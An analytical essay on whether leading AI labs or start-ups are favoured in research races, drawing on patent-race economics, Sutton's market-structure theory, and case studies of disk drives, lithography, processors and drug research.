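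Reinforcement learning probably has a threshold too. A model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward its successes, and Forethought reports that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute, and Gundlach, Barnett and Sanderson all studied pre-training or excluded later stages. This is a serious gap because much recent progress has come from reasoning models. A small firm can partly get around the threshold by downloading a capable open model and experimenting on that instead of pre-training its own.

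Laboratories' spending on experiments gives some idea of how much proof they think they need. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released accounted for only 9.6 percent of this. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models it never released. Some of the experiments were what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", in which a developer tests its plans before committing to the final run.

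Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
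| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

Firms behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and the estimates for all three are uncertain. Both MiniMax and Z.ai still did most of their spending outside the final run. OpenAI's spending in the last column was about 24 times Z.ai's and 41 times MiniMax's. The difference in actual experiments is harder to judge, because the column includes other work and experiments often leave chips idle.

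The gap has probably not closed since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, although much of that will go to serving customers.

High spending does not prove that so many experiments are necessary. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson cites, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there have been fewer frontier-scale training runs worldwide. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks experiments of that size are usually enough to pick out promising methods.

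Josephson presents this as an advantage for the rich laboratories, but his reply also allows for competition from a well-funded start-up. Three hundred chips cost roughly $300,000 to $650,000 a month at Denain and Wu's prices, so a start-up could pay for one such experiment, or even ten. OpenAI can run hundreds and keep the few methods that work, so it depends less on guessing correctly in advance. A small firm with unusually good judgment can compete on a particular idea, but it is at a disadvantage in any search that requires trying many ideas.

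### Exploiting it

Using a method at the frontier takes far more compute than developing it. The training run for xAI's Grok 4 took more than a thousand times as many operations as developing the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's catalogue. The experiments behind the Chinchilla result would cost a few hundred thousand dollars today. Anyone could read the conclusion for free, but the firms with the largest training runs saved the most money from it.

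A very good method can make up for a lot of missing compute. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. DeepSeek's final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's took 31 million on better chips. However, Meta used different methods and did not have the best model at the time. The comparison shows that a firm with better methods can beat a firm with more compute and worse methods. The same happens in the invented example while the firm with less compute has its method to itself.

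A small firm may find it harder to keep a method to itself if the gain depends on scale. Forethought argues that such methods become easier to discover as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that a large laboratory could hardly miss it. With less compute, the same discovery would take better judgment and more careful tuning. So a small firm can find such a method first through skill, but its rivals become more likely to discover it independently as their compute grows.

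Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot close the gap by inventing better algorithms, though it does not rule this out if there is a large breakthrough. That seems right for a firm that stays short of compute, but a start-up with convincing results from a mid-sized experiment can raise money and rent chips. Such results can take little compute to obtain, as they did for the transformer. The start-up's best chance would be a method that works noticeably better at that size, improves further with scale, and stays secret long enough for the firm to pay for a much larger training run.

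## Do models of research races favour the leader or the challenger?

An entrant that can afford to search for a new method may still lose if the incumbents search harder. Economists have modelled such contests since the 1970s, usually as a patent race in which the first firm to make a discovery wins a prize and the others get nothing. In AI, the prize would more often be some months as the only firm with a method. Whether a model favours the leader or the challenger depends on its assumptions about the invention and about what rivals can see and copy.

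### Races in which nobody can get ahead

In the simplest kind of model, which goes back to Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm's research effort sets its hazard rate, x. This is the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.08 a year has roughly an 8 percent chance of success in any year that the race lasts, and its chance of having succeeded by time t is

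1 − e^(−xt)

If several firms search independently, their hazard rates add up to X. The expected wait for the discovery is 1/X, and a firm with hazard rate x has an x/X chance of being first.

Loury assumed that firms pay for all their research at the start. In 1980 Lee and Wilde assumed instead that firms pay as they go, until somebody succeeds. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares the expected payoffs. If V is the value of winning, r is the discount rate and c(x) is the cost of effort, then, leaving aside any fixed cost of taking part, a firm expects

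paying up front: x × V / (r + X) − c(x)

paying as it goes: (x × V − c(x)) / (r + X)

In both models, the discovery comes sooner when more firms join the race, but the models differ on how each firm's effort changes. The table gives an invented example with a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Effort costs 1,600x² up front in one model and 500x² a year in the other, which makes their results match when there are two firms.

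| Firms | Hazard rate of each, paying up front | Expected wait | Hazard rate of each, paying as they go | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 11.3 years | 0.073 | 13.7 years |
| 2 | 0.082 | 6.1 years | 0.082 | 6.1 years |
| 4 | 0.068 | 3.7 years | 0.089 | 2.8 years |

A firm that pays up front invests less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to get its money back. A firm that pays as it goes has another consideration. Success brings it the prize but also ends a race in which it had a valuable chance, so its best effort satisfies

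marginal cost of effort = V − value of staying in the race

With more rivals, staying in the race is worth less to a firm, so it has more reason to hurry. Vickers warns that the firm does not necessarily spend more over the whole race, because the race is shorter. In the example, each firm's expected spending falls from about 20 with two firms to about 11 with four.

Frontier developers commit to some costs in advance, such as long contracts for chips, but they can cut others, such as salaries and rented computing time, if a project is no longer worth pursuing. Vickers tried to combine the two kinds of cost in one model and could not say in general whether more rivals would make each firm try harder.

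Experience gives no advantage in either model. A laboratory that has searched for ten years without success has the same chance of succeeding next year as a new start-up with the same budget. Economists call this memoryless search. The assumption may be fair for waiting for one brilliant idea, but Vickers points out that such a contest is not really a race, since nobody can be ahead.

Memoryless search can favour small firms as a group. Suppose one giant spends as much as ten start-ups combined, with the pay-as-you-go costs from the example. Because costs rise with the square of effort, the giant's hazard rate is only about 3.2 times that of a single start-up, and there is a 76 percent chance that one of the start-ups makes the discovery first. This result depends on the start-ups trying different approaches and on small experiments being useful, as they were for the transformer but not for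 every method.

### What each firm gains by winning

The models so far assume that every firm values the prize equally. An incumbent and an entrant usually value it differently, because the incumbent already has a business. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it does the research minus the profit it would earn if it did not.

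Kenneth Arrow applied this idea in 1962 to a monopolist that no rival threatens. Suppose its product earns 60, and a new product would replace it and earn 100. The monopolist would gain only 40 from the invention, while an outsider with no existing profits would gain 100. This replacement effect gives an incumbent less incentive to innovate, because the new product displaces profits it already earns.

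The result does not hold in every model. *Product Innovation Incentives* considers a new product that customers can buy alongside the old one. A monopolist can set both prices so that its products do not undercut each other, while an entrant has to compete with the old product. In the paper's model, this gives the monopolist the stronger incentive to innovate, provided that the new product is better than the old one.

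The bigger limitation is that Arrow assumes no entrant threatens the monopolist. If an entrant might make the invention, the incumbent cannot count on keeping its old profits. Gilbert and Newbery analysed this case in a 1982 paper on pre-emptive patenting, and Vickers explains their argument in detail.

Suppose an incumbent's monopoly is worth 100, and a new method would let an entrant offer a competing product. If the entrant gets the method, the two firms compete and earn 30 each. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 70 to keep the method from the entrant, while the entrant would pay at most 30 for it. If the method went to the highest bidder, the incumbent could buy it for slightly more than 30 and be almost 40 better off than if the entrant had bought it. The incumbent would gain from buying the method even if it never meant to use it.

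This is the efficiency effect. Competition lowers the firms' combined profit from 100 to 60 because customers pay less, so the incumbent can bid up to 40 more than the entrant. The same reasoning holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms do together.

In real research, unlike in an auction, the losers don't get their money back, so the timing of the spending matters. If the incumbent commits first, it has to spend 30 to make entry unprofitable. If the entrant has to commit first, it spends nothing because it knows the incumbent would outspend it, and the incumbent wins for almost nothing. Vickers finds it odd that moving second is such an advantage in a race. If both firms choose at the same time, neither has a single best amount to spend, and the entrant may win.

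The efficiency effect also weakens quickly when there is more than one way into the market. The incumbent has to win every method that would let the entrant in, and the entrant bids up to 30 for each. Paying 60 for two methods is worthwhile to protect 70, but paying 90 for three is not. In the version Vickers works through, with ordinary quantity competition, buying even two is not worthwhile. Researchers are already pursuing several routes to better AI, including improved reinforcement learning and world models, so buying up or beating every promising idea would probably be too expensive for an incumbent.

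Frontier AI also has several incumbents. Suppose three leaders earn 15 each, and a fourth firm would reduce everyone's profit to 9. Each leader would lose 6 if the fourth firm entered, but the entrant would gain 9, so it can outbid any one of them. Together the leaders would lose 18, more than the entrant would gain, so they would benefit from jointly keeping it out, but each would prefer the others to bear the cost. Vickers finds that such incumbents have a weaker incentive than an entrant to win a minor improvement but a stronger incentive to win a major one, because each also fears that another incumbent will get it.

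Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, made a different objection. If firms can sell a patent after the race, an entrant that is better at research will always win, because it can sell the invention to the incumbent and share in the monopoly profit. The incumbent keeps its monopoly, but the entrant does the inventing. Gilbert and Newbery replied that an incumbent able to buy inventions could also buy whatever made the entrant good at research. In AI, that would mean hiring the entrant's researchers or acquiring the company.

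Vickers thought that competition authorities would usually stop a monopolist from buying the rival patent. He also thought that much of a firm's research ability might not be for sale, for example if it came from accumulated experience. Where such deals are possible, though, a start-up can profit from a good idea without becoming an independent competitor.

### When the invention destroys the old product

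The efficiency effect requires that the entrant and the incumbent would share the market if the entrant succeeded. Economists call an invention drastic if it is so much better that the old product no longer limits what the inventor can charge.

Suppose the old model does a task at a cost of $6 and a new method does it for $2. The keenest customer would pay up to $10, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. A monopolist using the new method would then make the most profit by charging $6, halfway between $2 and $10. The owner of the old model cannot undercut that price without losing money, so the invention is drastic. If the new method had cost $4, the monopoly price would have been $7, and the old model could still have competed at $6.50.

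With demand of this kind, a method that only cuts costs can be drastic only if running the old model costs at least half of the most any customer would pay. For valuable work, running a model probably costs much less than that. So even a large compute-equivalent gain may leave incumbents with a business if it only makes existing capabilities cheaper. A method that produced capabilities the old models lacked would be more dangerous to them.

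If the invention is drastic, the winner gets everything and the loser gets nothing, whichever firm wins. The incumbent has no shared market to fear, so the efficiency effect disappears. Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that the entrant then tries harder if nobody knows when the discovery will come. Her argument, as Vickers presents it, adds one term to the pay-as-you-go race, the profit π that the incumbent earns each year from its old product:

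incumbent's expected payoff: (π + x₁ × V − c(x₁)) / (r + x₁ + x₂)

entrant's expected payoff: (x₂ × V − c(x₂)) / (r + x₁ + x₂)

Both firms still set the marginal cost of effort equal to V minus the value of staying in the race. That value is higher for the incumbent, because it earns π until a firm succeeds, so the incumbent puts in less effort. Slightly less effort makes it less likely to win, but its old profits can be expected to last longer.

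The size of this effect matters more for AI than its direction. If the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10 percent, the old product earns 5 a year and research at a hazard rate of x costs 500x² a year, the incumbent chooses a hazard rate of 0.062 and the entrant 0.080. The entrant then has a 57 percent chance of winning a race that should last about seven years. If research is a fifth as expensive, the race should last about a year and a half, and the entrant's chance falls to 52 percent, because an incumbent that expects to lose its old profits soon anyway gains little by delaying.

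| | Slow race | Fast race |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length | 7 years | 1.5 years |
| Entrant's chance of winning | 57% | 52% |
| Cost advantage in research that would make the incumbent an equal favourite | 28% | 11% |

The last row shows how much cheaper the incumbent's research would have to be to cancel the entrant's advantage. In a fast race, 11 percent would be enough. Leading laboratories that can run hundreds of large experiments could easily exceed that. Frontier developers also replace their models every few months, and competition limits what they earn from the old ones, so the replacement effect is probably weak among companies that sell only AI models. It may be stronger at Google, which has an advertising business that a new kind of AI product could displace.

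Most inventions fall between trivial and drastic, so both effects operate. Reinganum showed that the entrant still tries harder if the invention is close enough to drastic. She concluded that her result differed from Gilbert and Newbery's because she allowed for uncertainty. Vickers thinks this overstates the role of uncertainty, because she also assumed that the firms choose their efforts at the same time. An incumbent that could commit to its effort first might deter the entrant even if discovery were uncertain.

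Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that an incumbent that commits first has a stronger incentive to invest in research than any outsider, as long as entry into the race is free. The incumbent could not prolong its old profits by investing less, because new entrants would make up the difference. This reverses the common intuition that an incumbent can relax unless somebody threatens it. Etro also argues that frequent changes of leader are a sign of hidden barriers to entry.

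A binding order for billions of dollars' worth of chips could be the kind of commitment these models require. But it would be a weaker commitment than it looks if the developer could use the chips to serve customers instead.

### When rivals can see who is ahead

Knowledge usually builds up, because researchers learn from failed experiments and a laboratory that has already built training software and test sets can try its next idea faster. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modelled a race in which a firm's chance of success grows with experience and its rival can see how much experience it has.

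In their first example, two firms research at the same fixed speed and one has a slight head start. The prize is large enough to justify one firm researching until it succeeds, but not two firms researching until one of them does. The later firm never enters the race, however small the head start, because both firms know what would happen if it did. The leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. From then on the leader would never quit, so the follower would have to.

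The follower gives up even though it might have won by luck. It cannot overtake the leader in experience, so it is always less likely to win.

Another of their models lets firms change speed but see each other's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can stop, take one research step or take two. Suppose one step costs 8, two steps in the same period cost 20, and the prize is worth 100. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more knowledge wins, and if their knowledge is equal, each has an even chance.

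If the leader expected the follower to quit, it would take the cheaper single step, but then the follower could spend 20 to draw level and have an even chance of winning 100. The follower would quit if it expected the leader to take two steps. Each firm therefore randomises its choice. The leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time, and the follower tries to catch up only 24 percent of the time, so the follower wins about one race in twenty. On average, the follower's position is worth nothing and the leader's is worth 80. If both firms had needed one more step, each position would have been worth 30. A follower two or more steps behind gives up immediately.

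The possibility of leapfrogging keeps followers in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues use the word to mean overtaking the leader in relevant knowledge, not just making a lucky discovery from behind. Leapfrogging can happen if progress is hidden, because a follower may catch up before the leader notices. The shorter the delay before the leader can see a follower's progress, the closer the follower must be to stay in the race, and with no delay it quits however small the gap.

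A challenger can also overtake the leader if research comes in stages. A less experienced firm may get lucky, make the preliminary invention first, and move to the next stage while the leader is still on the first. The former leader may then be the one to give up. A completely new way of training AI models could work like this, since a firm that found it would not need all the experience its rivals had with the old way.

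Vickers and Christopher Harris modelled a race in which firms take turns to spend money and can see each other's positions. Who wins depends on how far each firm still has to go, but also on how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. If one firm has a large enough overall advantage across these factors, the other spends nothing and the leader proceeds at its own pace.

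In Vickers's example, speed rises as a power of spending. Suppose it rises with the square root and both firms are equally patient. With the values from the pre-emption example, an incumbent that values the prize at 70 can then be 1.5 times as far from the discovery as an entrant that values it at 30 and still make the entrant give up. An incumbent that only wants to keep the entrant out has a further advantage, because it doesn't have to finish. It can get close enough to make a threat credible, after which both firms may stop and nobody makes the discovery.

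These outcomes are extreme partly because the firms in the model know everything. Vickers also analysed races with several stages and uncertain success, which he and Harris returned to in a 1987 paper. In one of these races, firms compete hardest when they are close together and ease off once one has a lead. The follower still makes some effort, although the leader is then very likely to win.

Followers in AI behave more like the firms in this last version, since Meta and the Chinese laboratories have not given up. Even xAI was still expanding when it rented a data centre to Anthropic. One reason followers continue is that a developer in second place can sell a slightly worse model at a lower price and hope to do better in the next round.

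Anyone can test a released AI model, but a laboratory can keep a stronger one secret for months, along with the method that produced it. This secrecy helps whichever firm has made progress that its rival doesn't know about. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model it helps followers, because the leader can't respond to their hidden progress. But a leader can hide its progress too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that share a risk of disaster. In that model, the longer a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond.

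### When one race follows another

A developer that wins one race has to enter the next, and its market position affects how much it wants to win again. Vickers shows that whether a series of races favours the leader or the challenger depends on how fiercely firms compete for customers.

Suppose customers buy ten units of a service, less one for each dollar of its price. The leader can supply it for $5 a unit and the laggard for $6, and somebody is about to find a method that costs $4.50 a unit. If the firms compete purely on price, the one with the lower cost takes the whole market by charging just under its rival's cost. With the new method, the leader would sell four units at nearly $6 each and earn about $6, while the laggard would have to undercut the leader's $5 cost, so it would sell five units and earn only about $2.50. Either firm would earn nothing if the other got the method, so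 the leader has more than twice the laggard's incentive to get it first.

Competition is gentler if each firm decides how much to supply and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. In that case, the laggard gains about $3.30 from getting the method and the leader about $3.20. The laggard gains slightly more because it is replacing a worse product, but it loses this advantage if the improvement is large or if it starts far behind.

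Vickers extends this to a series of inventions and finds that intense competition for customers can make a market more concentrated over time, while milder competition can let firms take turns in the lead. This weakens falling prices as evidence that a market will stay open, since low prices for one generation of models may make the next generation's leader harder to catch.

Frontier AI shows signs of both patterns. The steep price cuts suggest intense competition, but OpenAI, the early leader, did not simply extend its lead. Pure price competition probably describes the market for cheap, interchangeable models better than the market for the best ones, where customers may pay a lot for a model that can do something its rivals cannot.

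Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, used a related model to explain why innovation might rise with competition up to a point and then fall, forming an inverted U on a graph. If two firms are level, tougher competition lowers the profits of staying level, so each tries to get ahead by inventing something. If one firm is behind, tougher competition lowers the profit it could expect after catching up, so it puts less effort into research. As competition increases, level firms invent more and one pulls ahead sooner, so the industry spends more of its time with a leader and a discouraged follower, which beyond some point reduces innovation overall.

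They found this shape in data on British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low firms' profit margins were. The evidence is useful for AI but indirect, because it concerns how much an industry invents rather than which firm wins, and patents would miss most of what AI laboratories discover and keep secret. In the model, laggards must also catch up with the leader before they can overtake it. If an AI start-up can leapfrog the leader, tougher competition should discourage it less than the model predicts.

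The theory suggests that an average level of competition can be misleading. Two leaders with nearly equal models may be racing harder while firms a year behind are giving up. Total research spending could then rise even as the frontier becomes more concentrated.

### Which assumptions would have to hold for AI?

Most of these models assume that the winner takes the whole prize and that no one copies the method after the race. Quick copying would reduce both the inventor's gain and its rivals' losses. An entrant that would have gained 30 in the pre-emption example might gain only 5 if the incumbent soon offered the same product to its many existing customers, and the entrant would then have little reason to do the research. But copying also helps followers keep up with a leader that has found something first.

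Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an extreme case in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. In the model, no laboratory can get ahead because they all work from the same knowledge. In practice, the firm with the most compute would still gain the most from any shared method that works better at larger scale, as the transformer did.

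A single race can also meet the assumptions of models that favour opposite sides. An entrant has the stronger incentive to pursue a drastic invention, but if finding it takes years of accumulated knowledge, the entrant may never get close. Incremental improvements favour an incumbent in a market with one leader and one way to enter, but frontier AI has several leaders and several ways to enter. On balance, the theory implies that entrants have their best chance against the present leaders if the next important method depends little on past experience, does something that existing models cannot, and stays secret for a while.

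| Assumption | What would have to be true of AI | Firm it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental invention | The new method improves on current models, but customers would still buy the old ones at a lower price | A single dominant incumbent; an entrant if there are several incumbents or several ways in |
| Drastic invention | The new method makes existing models nearly worthless, and nobody knows when it will come | An entrant, but only slightly if the race is short |
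| Cumulative knowledge | Past experiments, software and data make the next discovery more likely | The leader |
| Memoryless knowledge | The next discovery needs a fresh idea that past work does not make more likely | Neither firm by itself; small firms as a group if cheap experiments are enough |
| Visible progress | Rivals learn of new methods and internal models almost immediately | The leader |
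| Hidden progress | Laboratories can keep methods and models secret for months | A close follower that can catch up unseen, or a leader that can extend its lead unseen |
| Strong imitation | Rivals can reproduce a new method within weeks | Followers, and the firm with the most compute if the gain grows with scale |
| Weak imitation | An inventor can keep a method long enough to train and sell a better model | Whichever firm invents it |

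## Who stayed ahead in other industries that compete on research?

In models of research races, the leader has the advantage under some assumptions and the challenger under others, so this section looks at industries where economists have measured what happened. The most useful studies cover hard disks, chip-making machines, computer processors and drugs. All four industries depend on expensive research, but each differs from frontier AI in ways that limit the comparison.

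### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

Goldstein and Salib expect competition in AI to last partly because the market is big enough to cover several developers' fixed costs. That will remain true only if the market grows faster than the costs do. The economist John Sutton argued that in some industries the costs keep pace, because firms choose how much to spend on research and a bigger market makes it worth spending more. Economists call such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because firms cannot get the money back and competition between them determines how much they spend. Sutton's *Market Structure* (2007) reviews the work that followed, which tries to explain why some industries are so much more concentrated than others.

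Suppose entering a market takes $1 billion of research, whatever the market's size, and firms have 20 percent of their sales left over to pay for it. A $10 billion market then supports two firms, and a $100 billion market supports twenty.

Things change if a firm can win customers by spending more. Let Y be the industry's total sales, R the leader's research spending and s the leader's share of sales. A firm that spent k times as much as the leader would have a better product, and would earn a × Y before paying for its research. Somebody will try this unless it loses money, so in a stable market

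k × R ≥ a × Y

The leader cannot keep spending more than it takes in, so R is at most s × Y. Putting the two together gives

s ≥ a / k

If a firm could win 60 percent of the industry's sales by spending three times as much as the leader, the leader must have at least 20 percent of the market. The size of the market, Y, cancels out, so this minimum is the same in a $10 billion market and a $1 trillion one. Sutton's alpha, which measures how much a firm can gain by outspending its rivals, is in effect the highest possible value of a/k, where a is the share of sales a firm would win by spending k times as much as the leader.

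The floor is much lower if research splits into separate paths. Suppose customers fall into ten equal groups, each needing its own line of research. Spending three times as much as the leader in one group now earns 60 percent of that group's sales, or 6 percent of the industry's, and the floor falls to 2 percent. Each group may still have a dominant firm without any firm dominating the whole industry.

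*Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found support for most of the theory's predictions. Markets where firms compete by raising their research or advertising budgets had a higher minimum concentration than other markets, and that minimum fell more slowly as the market grew.

Frontier AI probably has a high floor on concentration, because one model can serve programmers, lawyers and students, and scaling laws have let developers improve models fairly reliably by spending more. A shift to algorithms would lower the floor if research spending became a less dependable way to get a better model, since a firm would then gain less by outspending the leader. The floor would also fall if different uses needed separate research, for instance if robots needed world models that had little in common with office language models.

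Sharing technology should also lower concentration. Anderson and Sheldon (2011), in *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure*, extended Sutton's model to agricultural biotechnology, where firms had begun to license inventions to one another. In their version, licensing makes the industry less concentrated than Sutton's model implies, but some concentration remains no matter how large the market becomes.

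### Late incumbents and unsuccessful ones

A market can stay just as concentrated while its leaders change. The leading hard disk manufacturers changed often, with groups of firms entering and leaving as the industry moved from 14-inch disks to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used trade reports on 178 manufacturers to find out why. Only about half of the incumbents ever made disks of the next size, and those that did started roughly two years later than the entrants.

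Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, because both sizes went into desktop computers and so competed directly. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would swap one size for the other, and then how much profit a firm could expect with any given number of rivals. Finally, he estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms entered, switched or left between 1981 and 1998.

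He then used the fitted model to simulate the industry's history with one influence removed at a time. To remove the replacement effect, for example, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one making old disks and the other free to make new ones. The table shows how far incumbents lagged behind entrants in each simulation, measured as the average gap in the percentage of firms that had adopted the new disks.

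| Simulation | Incumbents' lag (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Industry as estimated | 10 |
| Incumbents don't worry about losing old sales | 5 |
| Firms don't try to pre-empt their rivals | 16 |
| Incumbents have no cost advantage | 52 |

So the replacement effect accounts for about half of the lag. The published version, Igami (2017), raised the estimate to at least 57 percent. The incentive to pre-empt rivals encouraged incumbents to switch sooner. In the fitted model, an incumbent's chance of switching rose to 37 percent a year around 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1 percent, because a dozen firms were already making the new disks and one more would gain little.

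Incumbents' cost advantage is the least secure of these findings. Igami estimated that innovating cost an incumbent 1.99, in the model's units, and an entrant 4.60. But the entrant's figure includes the cost of setting up a business that the entrant could later sell for 4.00. Igami points out that entrants might have been better at the innovation itself if that setup cost is excluded. He also could not calculate meaningful standard errors for these costs.

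Most of the entrants did not stay in business, even though they moved first. At their peaks, ten entrants made only the new disks and seven incumbents made both sizes. By 1998, three of the entrants and four of those incumbents were left, and all the incumbents that never switched were gone.

Like the disk industry, AI moves quickly from one generation to the next, and its leaders have some of the same advantages over newcomers. But disk makers shared their technical plans and all knew what the next product would be. The hard part was getting a smaller disk to work and manufacturing it in volume. The study is therefore better evidence about who adopts a known method than about who discovers one. The replacement effect is probably also weaker in AI.

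Established makers of chip-making machines tried to stay ahead and failed. Photolithographic aligners, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, went through several major redesigns. In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, Henderson (1993) used a detailed field study to compare two explanations for the failure, that established firms had less to gain from a radical design than entrants did and that they were worse at developing it. Henderson found that the established firms' research on radical designs was less productive than the entrants'.

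*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), an earlier study of the same industry, explains how experience can become a handicap. A firm that has made one kind of machine for years learns how the machine's parts affect each other, and it organises its teams and communication around that knowledge. An architectural innovation keeps most of the parts but changes how they fit together. Because the firm's knowledge of the parts is still good, it may not notice that its knowledge of how they fit together has become misleading. Henderson and Clark found that established firms almost always spent a lot on developing the next kind of machine, but very few of them succeeded with it.

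This seems to contradict Igami's finding that incumbents had a cost advantage, but the two industries faced different problems. A 3.5-inch disk drive was a smaller version of something incumbents already knew how to make, while a new aligner could require engineers to rethink the whole machine. Henderson also warned that a researcher who tests only firms' incentives will get misleading results if their organisations matter too. Igami partly avoids this by estimating costs separately for incumbents and entrants, but it is unclear from his figures whether the incumbents overcame organisational problems or never had any.

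Reasoning models were closer to the disk case, since developers trained them on top of language models they already had. A successor to the transformer might be closer to lithography if it made what the leaders had learned from large training runs misleading. Even then, AI laboratories may be less likely to misjudge a rival's design than the makers of aligners were, because they can test it on a small scale and measure the result within days. Lithography's history of failing incumbents also did not prevent concentration, since a single Dutch company now dominates the most advanced part of the industry.

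### How a weaker rival kept up

Entrants did much worse in processors for personal computers. Cyrix, Transmeta and VIA tried to enter the market during the 1990s and early 2000s, and none succeeded. Intel and its long-standing rival AMD sold 95 percent of the chips. AMD spent 20 percent of its revenue on research, compared with Intel's 11 percent, but its chips trailed Intel's for years until the Athlon caught up in 2000.

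Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, built a model of the processor market from quarterly data for 1993 to 2004. Processors suit this kind of study because anyone can measure their quality with speed tests, much as benchmarks measure AI models. Goettler and Gordon estimated what buyers would pay for speed and how much faster each firm's chips became for a given research budget. They then used the model to simulate the market without AMD.

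| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Speed of innovation (Intel and AMD = 100) | 100 | 104.2 |
| Consumers' gains, per year | $298 billion | $12 billion less |

Without AMD, Intel would have charged about 50 percent more and used some of the extra profit to innovate slightly faster. Consumers would still have been worse off, because the higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of faster chips. Returns to research also fell steeply: in the first row, twice the spending produced only 4 percent more progress.

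A monopolist keeps innovating in this model because its old chips compete with its new ones. People kept a computer for 3.3 years on average, and 82 percent of the computers bought in 2004 replaced an older one, so Intel had to give its own customers a reason to upgrade. This pressure is much weaker in AI, because most customers pay for a model as they use it and don't own last year's version. AI is also gaining new customers quickly, and Goettler and Gordon found that two rivals innovate faster than a monopolist if enough new customers keep arriving. Their main result is therefore poor evidence that a single AI leader would innovate faster.

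Their results on spillovers, meaning what a firm learns from its rivals' research, are more useful. Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology, and in the model a firm that has fallen behind can improve more easily. Goettler and Gordon simulated a contest between two equally capable firms and gradually weakened the spillovers. At first both firms innovated faster, because each could keep more of the benefit of its work. Once the spillovers became weak enough, the firm that fell behind stopped innovating, and then the leader slowed down. Innovation was fastest when spillovers were at about 40 percent of their estimated strength, and it was then 11 percent faster than under a monopoly. With no spillovers, one firm eventually dominated.

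A follower may therefore depend on learning from the leader, even though this reduces the leader's reward. AI laboratories mostly don't license their methods to each other, so followers have to learn them in other ways.

A follower also needs customers. In 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims that it had rewarded computer makers for using only Intel chips. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, shutting AMD out of more of the market steadily raised profit margins. Innovation sped up slightly until AMD was shut out of half the market, then slowed.

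In 1956 Bell, the dominant telephone company, had to share its inventions but kept its customers. Bell, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its existing patents without charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the settlement did not affect. Outside telecommunications, other companies built on Bell's inventions more than before, and the increase lasted for years. Inside telecommunications there was no such increase, because Bell still controlled the market for telephone equipment and newcomers had nobody to sell to.

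If a leading AI laboratory had to publish its methods, how much its rivals gained might depend, as with Bell, on what else they lacked. A start-up that knew the methods would still need enough chips to use them, and would struggle to sell a general-purpose model to companies already tied to a rival's cloud and office software. It might do better with a specialised product the leader had neglected. The comparison is loose, because Bell's inventions were already written down in patents. AI laboratories keep much of what they know in private code and in their employees' heads, and a licence would not transfer that knowledge as easily.

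### Size, racing and acquisitions in drug research

Drug companies are more like AI laboratories in that they run many uncertain research projects at once. Rebecca Henderson, who also studied lithography, and Iain Cockburn obtained internal records from ten large drug companies. The records covered more than 17 years and showed how much each company spent on each research programme and what the programme produced.

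In *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, an early version of their work, Henderson and Cockburn (1993) found no evidence that doubling a programme, or a whole company's research, more than doubled its output. But programmes benefited from belonging to a larger and more varied research effort, because they could share fixed costs, use knowledge gained in other programmes and make better use of discoveries from elsewhere. In the published version, Henderson and Cockburn (1996) concluded that larger research efforts were more productive, partly because they were more varied.

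A leading AI laboratory probably has the same advantage. Its work on training data can help its work on reinforcement learning, and both can use the same software and test sets. Large laboratories may gain even more from this than drug companies do, because all of the work can go into one model. But the study covered only major companies, so it doesn't show how a small firm with a single good idea compares with them.

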